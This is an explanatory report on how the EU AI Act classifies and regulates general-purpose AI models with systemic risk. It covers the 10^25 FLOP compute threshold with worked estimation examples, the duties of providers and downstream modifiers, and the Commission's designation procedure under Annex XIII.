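# General-purpose AI models with systemic risk under the EU AI Act: classification, risk management, cybersecurity and incident reporting

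## What the EU rules require and when they began to apply

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. Much of it concerns AI in particular settings, such as border control, policing or self-driving cars, but Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that a developer trains once and many other firms then build into their own products. Every provider of such a model must document it and comply with copyright rules. A smaller group, the providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models), must also test their models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and attack, and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises both groups through its AI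 Office and has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

### Models, systems and the systemic-risk class

The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act uses recital 97, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs before the articles, to distinguish AI models from AI systems. A model is a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. For example, a chatbot that people open in a browser is a system, and its model is the trained network that produces the replies.

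The two also carry different labels, which are easy to confuse. "High-risk" applies to systems and depends largely on their purpose, while "systemic risk" applies to general-purpose models and depends on how capable or influential the model is. One company can owe duties under both labels for a single product. According to Recital 97, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, when a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system on the market, the duties for models continue to apply alongside those for systems.

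The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition contains no numerical threshold, but the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add one. Under them, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, a measure of training compute) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, that much compute is typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large dataset. The test is only indicative, because a model above the threshold may lack generality and one below it may have enough.

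Two linked definitions then determine which models face the stricter rules. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the best models improve, so a model that was at the frontier when released can later fall below it.

Systemic risk, under Article 3(65), has several elements:

- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.
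- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the model's developer through the firms that build on the model to the people who use their products.

A dangerous ability in a model that thousands of products share might meet this definition, but a badly configured customer-service bot at one company hardly would. Recital 110, which the law firm Hannes Snellman prints beside the articles in its edition of *Chapter V*, gives examples that include lower barriers to making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, models that copy themselves or train other models, interference with critical infrastructure, and disinformation. The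 list is open-ended and also includes harmful bias and discrimination, so the legislators were not thinking only of catastrophes.

A general-purpose AI model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page (text consolidated to 27 July 2026). Under Article 51(1)(a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

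### Who counts as a provider

The duties fall on the provider, which Article 3(3) defines as whoever develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, for payment or free of charge. A firm that hires a contractor to train a model and then releases it under its own brand is therefore the provider. "Placing on the market" means first making the model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. According to the Commission's FAQ, this includes offering the model through an API, a download, a cloud service or an application. It also includes using the model in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

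Under the Commission's guidelines, companies that adapt someone else's model rarely become providers. They do so only if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute, a threshold that is not in the Act itself.

The AI Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union", under Article 2(1)(a) as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law. A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it, by written mandate, before the model reaches the market. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other obligations, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years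 after the model's release, and answers the AI Office's reasoned requests. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why.

It is less clear when the duties start. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Yet Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and a provider may have to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model before training has finished. Under the Commission's FAQ, a provider that contests the classification and loses is subject to the stricter duties from the moment its model met the compute threshold, which suggests that the duties can start before the model goes on the market. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has final authority to interpret the Act, could read Article 2(8) in a way that is more favourable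 to developers.

Providers of open-source general-purpose models are exempt from some obligations, but under Article 53(2) the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the exemption covers models under a free and open-source licence whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), architecture and usage information are public. Their providers need not draw up the technical documentation for authorities or the information pack for firms that build on the model, and Article 54 exempts them from appointing a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The AI Office has a practical reason to hear early about open releases in particular, because compliance measures may be harder to put in place after the model is released, according to Recital 112.

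### The four additional duties

Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to downstream firms, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content. Article 55(1) adds four more duties for providers of systemic-risk models.

- Model evaluation. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave or to get round its safeguards, and the provider must document it. Recital 114 places the evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" and leaves room for both internal and independent external testers.
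- Risk assessment and mitigation. The provider must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they arise from the model's development, its release or its use. Recital 114 describes this as continuous work over the model's whole life.
- Serious incidents. The provider must track and document relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report it "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.
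- Cybersecurity. The provider must ensure an adequate level of protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 115 mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures and theft of the model.

A separate duty to notify the Commission, in Article 52, comes before all of these in practice.

Article 55 is worded very generally for a provision enforced by fines. It names no particular test, sets no acceptable level of risk, gives no deadline in days for reporting incidents, and does not specify which attackers a provider's security must withstand. A company that read only the Act would know what kinds of work it had to do but very little about how much would be enough. Most of the practical detail is in two other documents, neither of which has the force of the Act.

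### What binds and what does not

The Act is an EU regulation, so its articles bind providers directly, without having to be written into national law. The recitals help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, set out the Commission's interpretation of which models are general-purpose, who the provider is, when a modification counts, and which open-source releases qualify for the exemption. According to the Commission's FAQ, the guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that departs from them should expect to defend its own interpretation. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*,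 which covers the Commission's guidance up to July 2026, lists no later version.

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, to help providers comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are relevant to all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the Commission and the member states have confirmed that the Code is an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance.

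A code of practice assessed as "adequate" has less legal effect than a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 55(2), a provider that complies with a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning it is presumed to have met its duties, so far as the standard covers them, unless someone shows otherwise. Following a code creates no such presumption. Providers may "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears, but the Commission can still conclude that a signatory has fallen short of the Act.

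The EU legislators spelled this out in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending law (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*). According to recital 41, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Omnibus also rewrote Article 56(6) to remove the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and so give it general validity across the EU. The Commission must still assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and publish the result.

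Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved code of practice", although the approval procedure no longer exists. Recital 41 addresses this by stating that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but it cites Article 54(2), which is about authorised representatives. The legislators presumably meant Article 55(2).

A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duties as a signatory. It must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" and explain to the Commission why they are adequate. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act* says that signing brings a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other ways of proving compliance.

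### The timetable

The duties began to apply a year before the means of enforcing them. Under Article 113, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Chapter V, which contains all the duties described above, has applied since 2 August 2025. Article 101, which covers fines for providers of general-purpose models, was excepted from that date. The Commission's powers to supervise and investigate these providers are in Chapter IX, which is not among the chapters that applied early, so they began to apply on the Act's general date, 2 August 2026.

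| Date | What changed for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act entered into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The definitions began to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties began to apply to newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gained its enforcement powers, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |

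A provider that released a systemic-risk model in the autumn of 2025 had to meet all four duties immediately, though the Commission could not yet fine it for failing to do so. The Commission also promised that, during the first year only, the AI Office would treat signatories as acting in good faith if they did not fully implement every commitment immediately, and would work with them towards full compliance.

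Under Article 111(3), providers of models that were already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Until then, the law can treat two equally capable models differently because one was released in July 2025 and the other in September.

The Digital Omnibus changed none of these dates, although it postponed the main obligations for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. It also left Article 51 unchanged, including both routes into the class and the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can amend that threshold by delegated act, without a new law, and says on its overview page that it is "currently under review".

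## Estimating training compute against the 10^25 threshold

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but it gives no method for estimating that compute. The non-binding annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provides one.

The Commission expects a provider to make its first estimate before pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The provider must already have planned its computing capacity by then, so it can roughly estimate the total compute. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the provider should keep tracking its actual and expected compute for the rest of the model's life, because later training can push the total over the threshold.

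### What counts towards the total

As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Recital 111 mentions pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, and the annex adds detail. The total includes:

- all computation that directly updates the model's parameters, at any stage of training;
- the computation used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including data that the provider later throws away (if a model writes 100 samples and the provider trains on the best 10, all 100 count);
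- the training behind any existing weights that the provider merges into the model or uses as its starting point.

Providers can leave out:

- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since a provider may be unable to tell it apart from other public data;
- evaluations and red-teaming, which only diagnose the model;
- exploratory research and failed experiments, which help only through what the staff learn from them;
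- the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where one model learns from the outputs of another;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
- the recomputation of activations, which means repeating intermediate calculations to save memory.

A model distilled from a larger parent model can fall below the threshold even when the parent exceeds it because, as the European Commission confirms in its FAQ, the parent's own training compute does not count toward the new model's total. Suppose a provider has a parent model with 200 billion parameters that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The provider uses it to generate 10 trillion tokens of private text (a token is a word or part of a word), then trains a new model with 20 billion parameters on all of it. Generating the text takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training on it takes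 1.2 × 10^24, so the new model's total is 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the threshold. If the provider had started from the parent's weights instead, all 4 × 10^25 FLOP would have counted.

Compute also accumulates across releases. The Commission treats everything that one provider develops from the same large pre-training run as a single model, even if the provider sells a later version under a new name. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore cross the threshold if its provider used another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to improve it. This is open to some dispute, because recital 111 refers to activities that enhance the model "prior to deployment", while the guidelines call for monitoring compute throughout the lifecycle. The annex also does not explain how to treat two variants branching from one pre-training run. The general rule suggests counting only the compute that contributed to each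 variant, but a regulator that regards them as one model might add together the compute from both branches.

A provider may estimate training compute by any method, provided that in its best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. It should document its assumptions and the uncertainty. If it reports 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, the true value could be from about 7.5 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25. The margin does not change the threshold, because the duty to notify depends on the estimate itself. A provider whose honest best estimate is 9.5 × 10^24 does not have to notify, even though the true figure could be above 1.2 × 10^25.

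### Estimating from the architecture

The annex describes two methods. The architecture-based method counts the operations that the model's design requires. In general, this is the number of training passes multiplied by the number of operations in each pass. For large language models of the ordinary "dense" kind, which use all their parameters for every token, there is a well-known shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

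Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The forward pass, in which the model processes the token, takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. Generating text needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 × P operations per token.

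The shortcut is convenient before training starts, when the provider knows the planned model and dataset sizes but has no hardware logs. It can be misleading in several situations.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for any one token, and is trained on 20 trillion tokens. If P is the total number of parameters, the formula gives 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, far above the threshold. If P is only the active parameters, it gives 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. The second figure is correct because the unused parameters add no operations. The annex defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for some dense models, so a provider of a mixture-of-experts model should use the general method and count the operations in each pass.

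Reinforcement learning causes the opposite error, an underestimate. In this stage the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training reinforces the better ones. A provider that enters only its pre-training tokens as D leaves out the whole stage. If it adds just the tokens the model learned from, it still misses the compute used to generate the other attempts. The annex does not mention reinforcement learning, but its general rule covers both generating attempts and training on them, and it explicitly counts discarded synthetic data. It is less clear whether the compute used to run a reward model counts, since the annex excludes only the compute used to train one.

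The shortcut can also underestimate compute when inputs are long, because it ignores most of the work of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others in its context. The omitted compute, as a fraction of 6 × P × D, is roughly the context length divided by 12 times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside the model). For a width of 8,192, training on contexts of 8,192 tokens adds about 8%. At 131,072 tokens, attention can take about as much compute as everything else. The Commission's footnote compares the context length with the number of parameters instead of the width. This looks like a mistake, because a model with a billion parameters would pass that test even with a context of a billion tokens.

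### A worked example

For a hypothetical dense model with 60 billion parameters, pre-trained on 20 trillion tokens, the shortcut gives 6 × (60 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

The provider then uses the model to generate 5 trillion tokens of private synthetic text and trains it further on the best 1 trillion. During reinforcement learning, the model generates 12 trillion tokens of attempts and is trained on 3 trillion of them.

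| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 60 billion × 20 trillion | 7.20 × 10^24 |
| Writing synthetic text | 2 × 60 billion × 5 trillion | 0.60 × 10^24 |
| Training on the text it keeps | 6 × 60 billion × 1 trillion | 0.36 × 10^24 |
| Generating attempts in reinforcement learning | 2 × 60 billion × 12 trillion | 1.44 × 10^24 |
| Learning from the selected attempts | 6 × 60 billion × 3 trillion | 1.08 × 10^24 |
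| Total | | 10.68 × 10^24 |

The later stages add about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the total to 1.07 × 10^25, so the presumption applies. If the provider left out the compute used for generation and counted only the compute that directly updated the parameters, it would get 8.64 × 10^24 and wrongly conclude that the model was below the threshold. The Commission uses this narrower count for models without systemic risk, including for the indicative test of 10^23 FLOP, so a provider could easily use it here by mistake.

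Making the synthetic text publicly accessible would remove 0.6 × 10^24 from the total, and the model would still be just above the threshold, at 1.008 × 10^25.

### Estimating from the hardware

The hardware-based method starts from the chips and how long they ran:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is average utilisation, the share of that peak speed achieved in training. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds up the results. This method suits models for which there is no simple formula. The annex uses it for an image generator that took 200,000 A100 chip-hours to train. With a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

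Utilisation is usually the weakest part of the estimate. Monitoring software often displays the share of time that a chip was busy, which can be close to 100% while the chip performs well under half of its possible arithmetic. A figure that includes recomputed activations is also too high, because the annex excludes them. Peak speed depends on the number format, and many chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so the provider should use the peak speed for the format it trained in.

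Estimates based on chip-hours can be far off, as one of the annex's own examples shows. It estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for a language model with one billion parameters, based on 370,000 hours on H100 chips and an assumed utilisation of 50%. By the 6 × P × D formula, using that much compute would require more than 100 trillion training tokens, while the largest dataset among the annex's other examples has 36 trillion. The likely explanation is that the real utilisation was much lower than 50% or that the chip-hours included other work. The models in both examples are far below 10^25, so the error does not affect their classification, but the same assumption could put a larger model on the wrong side of the threshold.

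For the invented model with 60 billion parameters, suppose the logs show 8,000 H100 chips in use for 61 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and the engineers measured 40% utilisation during pre-training. Applying that figure to the whole period gives 1.67 × 10^25 FLOP. This is 56% more than the architecture-based estimate, a gap too large to attribute to the 30% margin.

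To reconcile the two figures, the provider has to split the logs by stage:

- Pre-training took 28 days at 40% utilisation, which gives 7.66 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Synthetic data generation, further training and reinforcement learning took another 28 days. Generating text one token at a time uses chips inefficiently, and measured utilisation was only 18%, which gives 3.45 × 10^24.
- The remaining 5 days went on evaluations and abandoned experiments, which do not count.

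The total is now 1.11 × 10^25 FLOP, about 4% above the architecture-based estimate of 1.07 × 10^25. Attention compute that the shortcut ignores could explain the remaining difference. The Commission asks for two significant figures in a notification, and both estimates round to 1.1 × 10^25.

A provider near the threshold would benefit from running both calculations, because they tend to go wrong for different reasons. The architecture-based estimate may omit stages of training, while the hardware-based estimate may rely on wrong utilisation figures or include chip time spent on other work.

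### When another company modifies the model

A company that fine-tunes or otherwise changes someone else's model (a downstream modifier) has to compare the compute it uses for the modification with one third of the original model's training compute. Under the guidelines, the modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and exceeding the one-third threshold indicates such a change.

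One third of the invented model's 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP is about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so a modifier would have to train the model on roughly 10 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens of legal or medical text would take 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, about one ten-thousandth of that amount. The European Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking. It chose a relative threshold because the same training data takes more compute to process on a larger model, so a fixed number would treat modifiers of large and small models differently.

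Many developers do not publish their training compute. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold defaults to one third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a systemic-risk model, and one third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models.

The fallback makes little difference for the invented model, but it is much stricter for the largest ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3. One third of that is about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 46 times the fallback threshold. A modifier of such a model therefore has a strong reason to find a usable estimate. The guidelines do not specify whether an outside estimate like Epoch AI's is good enough.

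When a modifier of a systemic-risk model crosses the line, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must then:

- notify the Commission, giving its compute estimate and how it reached it;
- meet the four additional duties in Article 55;
- meet the Article 53 duties, with documentation that covers only the modification, and a copyright policy and training summary that cover only the data used for it;
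- appoint an authorised representative if it is based outside the EU.

The guidelines narrow a modifier's duties under Article 53 but do not narrow those under Article 55 in the same way. The modifier may therefore have to assess the risks of the whole modified model, including capabilities it had no part in creating.

It may also be unclear who made the modification, because some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API without giving them the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and considers that control over the weights may be an important factor, which would tend to favour treating the original developer as the one who made the modification.

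A modifier can also bring a model into the systemic-risk class. Suppose the original provider had stopped after pre-training, at 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and another company had added the remaining 3.5 × 10^24. The second company becomes a provider because it added more than one third of the original compute. The pre-training compute also counts, so the total is 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP and the presumption applies.

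A modified model can exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold even when the modification is too small to make the modifier a provider under the one-third test. If the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the modifier adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the addition is only 22% of the original. Since the original provider's own model remains below the threshold, apparently nobody would have to notify the Commission of the modified model. The Commission could still conclude that the change was significant, because the one-third test is only indicative.

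### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI has published a list of 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, covering releases up to about mid-2025. OpenAI made eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five. Inflection, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu made two each, and Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and NVIDIA one each. All are language or multimodal models except the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3.

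The number is uncertain, mainly because most of these developers do not disclose enough to apply either formula. Epoch AI rates nine of its estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and the other ten as speculative, including those for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. It also identifies 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out.

For several models, Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this technique on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its figure for Claude 3 Opus is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so an overestimate of that size would put the model's actual compute below the threshold. Epoch AI lists Inflection-2.5 at 10^25 FLOP, which is equal to the threshold. The developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which Epoch AI calculates as 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI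 chose the higher figure because Inflection-2.5 performs better than its predecessor, for which the company had reported 10^25 FLOP.

The list also differs from a count of systemic-risk models under the Act. It includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training at the time, and it covers models regardless of whether they are on the EU market. It also lists reasoning models such as o1 separately, though Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 on an existing frontier model. If o1 and that model share a pre-training run, the Commission would regard them as one model.

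The number has probably grown considerably since then. In April 2026, the journalist Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. All of those would also exceed 10^25 FLOP, as would an unknown number of models between the two thresholds.

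More recent information from Anthropic suggests some caution about such figures. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and public estimates of their compute have typically been too high, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification relayed by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post. Anthropic's statement does not specify which of these models, if any, are below 10^25. If outsiders have also overestimated the compute used for other companies' models, some of those that Epoch AI places just above the threshold may be below it.

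## Designation of a model for its reach or impact

A general-purpose model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still be classified as a systemic-risk model. The compute threshold only creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities, so a model below it that matches the most advanced models also meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a). A model that doesn't meet that condition is classified as a systemic-risk model only if the Commission designates it. According to the European Commission's page, Article 51(1)(b) allows the Commission to do so if it finds, after considering the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those described in point (a).

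### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

The Digital Omnibus left the annex unchanged. The annex's wording in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended law matches the older text at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission must take all seven criteria into account, but the annex neither weights them nor sets a minimum number that a model must meet. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the decision should rest on "an overall assessment".

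- (a) The number of parameters. On its own this is a poor guide to capability, especially for mixture-of-experts models and for distilled models, which can perform much better than their size suggests.
- (b) The quality or size of the dataset, "for example measured through tokens". Because of the word "or", a small but carefully selected dataset can count in favour of designation. The annex offers no measure of quality.
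- (c) Training compute, measured in FLOP or indicated by estimated cost, training time or energy consumption. The Commission can consider how close a model comes to 10^25 FLOP, and it can use the substitutes when a developer does not publish its compute.
- (d) The types of input and output, including the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each. A speech or video model might be the best of its kind with far less compute than a leading language model. The annex also mentions biological sequences, although a model that handles only those may lack the generality of a general-purpose model, in which case it cannot enter the class at all.
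- (e) Benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities. These include the number of tasks the model can do without additional training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to. For the models behind AI agents, the European Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive".
- (f) Whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market due to its reach. The annex presumes this at 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.
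- (g) The number of registered end-users. Here the annex sets no figure, and it does not limit the count to people in the EU. Many people use a model through another company's product and register only with that company, so the model provider's own count may leave most of them out.

Only criterion (f) specifies a number. The Commission can update the criteria by delegated act, and its Joint Research Centre has worked with outside experts on methods for deciding when a model might pose systemic risks. That work ran from September 2024 to June 2025 and produced six reports, including one on compute thresholds and one on a framework for categorising models (European Commission, 2025).

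### What 10,000 business users establish

Once a provider has made its model available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU, the Commission presumes that the model has a high impact on the internal market. This presumption satisfies criterion (f) but is not enough to classify the model as one with systemic risk. The provider has no additional duties until the Commission has also weighed the other criteria and adopted a decision designating the model.

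The compute presumption has a much stronger effect because it concerns the condition in Article 51(1)(a), and a provider whose model meets that condition must notify the Commission. Article 52 contains no similar duty for a provider that reaches 10,000 business customers, so the Commission has to find out in some other way.

The annex does not define "registered business user". A company with an API account would seem to qualify, even if it rarely uses the account, since the provider need only have made the model "available" to it. A company that downloads open weights without registering probably does not qualify, however much it depends on the model. The annex also leaves unclear how to count businesses whose only account is with a cloud platform that offers the model.

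User numbers have a more direct effect under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. A service with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU qualifies for designation on that basis alone, without an assessment of its capabilities. The Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox on 31 August 2026 and gave them until the end of November to comply, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). It treated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to *EU designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox for enhanced Digital Services Act scrutiny* (Hetzscholdt, 2026).

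ChatGPT's designation covers the service and does not classify the models behind it as having systemic risk under the AI Act. ChatGPT's user figures could still serve as evidence under criterion (g).

### How the procedure starts

The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. Researchers, competitors and customers may pass on their concerns, but only the panel can issue a qualified alert.

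The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026. They serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, and most work in academia, according to the European Commission. No country may have more than three nationals on the panel.

The panel may send an alert when it has reason to suspect either that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions in Article 51. Under Article 90(3), on the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the alert must give reasons and contain at least:

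- the provider's point of contact;
- a description of the relevant facts and the panel's reasons for the alert;
- any other information that the panel considers relevant, including information it has gathered itself.

At least a simple majority of the panel's members must agree to an alert, under the implementing regulation reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). That means 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled. The majority is required because of an alert's possible implications for the provider (recital 10). The panel can later correct or withdraw an alert through a secure interface that the AI Office must supply.

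An alert does not oblige the Commission to designate the model. After informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, the Commission may use its investigative powers to assess the matter.

Article 52(4) lets the Commission designate a model after an alert about a concrete risk, under Article 90(1)(a), but does not mention alerts under Article 90(1)(b), which are about whether a model meets the conditions for classification. This gap in the cross-references should make little practical difference, because the Commission can still act on its own initiative after reading such an alert.

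The Commission has a separate power, under Article 52(1), to designate a model that presents systemic risks if it was not notified of the model. Under recital 113, included in Hannes Snellman's edition of Chapter V, this power covers models that meet the requirements for classification as having systemic risk but whose status was unknown or whose provider failed to notify the Commission. The choice of power may matter to a provider because Article 52(5) provides for reassessment only of designations made under Article 52(4).

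### When the duties start and how they can end

Article 52 sets no start date for a provider's duties after designation and no transition period. Under Article 297 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a decision addressed to a particular company takes effect when the company receives notice of it. The four additional duties would therefore probably begin that day, unless the decision set a later date. The provider of a model that was on the EU market before 2 August 2025 could presumably still rely on the general deadline of 2 August 2027.

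A model designated for its reach will usually already be in wide use. Its provider would have to carry out evaluations that, under recital 114, should take place "in particular" before release, while customers continued to use the model. A provider that had published the weights under an open-source licence would also lose its exemption from the documentation duties, and it could not recall the copies that others had downloaded.

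The provider can ask the Commission to reassess the designation once six months have passed. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". A large fall in the number of business users or the release of much more capable models by competitors might be such a reason. Arguing that the original decision was wrong would not be enough by itself.

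The Commission must take the request into account but can decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and maintains the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again. For example, the provider of a model designated on 1 March 2027 could first ask on 1 September. If the Commission maintained the designation on 1 December, the provider could ask again on 1 June 2028. Article 52 does not suspend the provider's duties in the meantime.

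The Commission must also ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential information.

### Whether impact alone is enough

Article 51(1)(b) refers to an "impact" equivalent to what point (a) describes, but point (a) describes only capabilities. Article 3(65) also ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. It is therefore uncertain whether the Commission could designate a model with modest capabilities only because a large part of Europe's accounting software depended on it.

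On a broad reading, the Commission could designate a model for its impact even if the model lacks frontier capabilities. Article 51(1)(b) presents capabilities and impact as alternatives, and the reference to impact would add very little if the Commission always had to find frontier capabilities too. Recital 111 supports this reading by naming "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. Recital 110 adds that systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach. The consultancy EY (2025) takes a view close to the broad reading, saying that the Commission may designate models below the compute threshold on criteria that include performance, usage and risk profile.

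Under a narrow reading, the model must have high-impact capabilities, and its reach only helps to show how far any harm could spread. This reading fits the definition in Article 3(65) and another part of recital 111, which says that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". It also makes better sense of Article 55, which requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A model without high-impact capabilities has no systemic risks as the Act defines them, so its provider would have nothing to assess or mitigate.

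A compromise is possible, because "equivalent" need not mean identical and the Commission has to make an overall assessment. Wide reach could make up for a moderate gap in capabilities. A model slightly behind the frontier might then qualify if thousands of companies used it, while a much weaker model would not. This reading gives some meaning to both the word "impact" and the definition of systemic risk, but the Act does not specify how large the gap could be.

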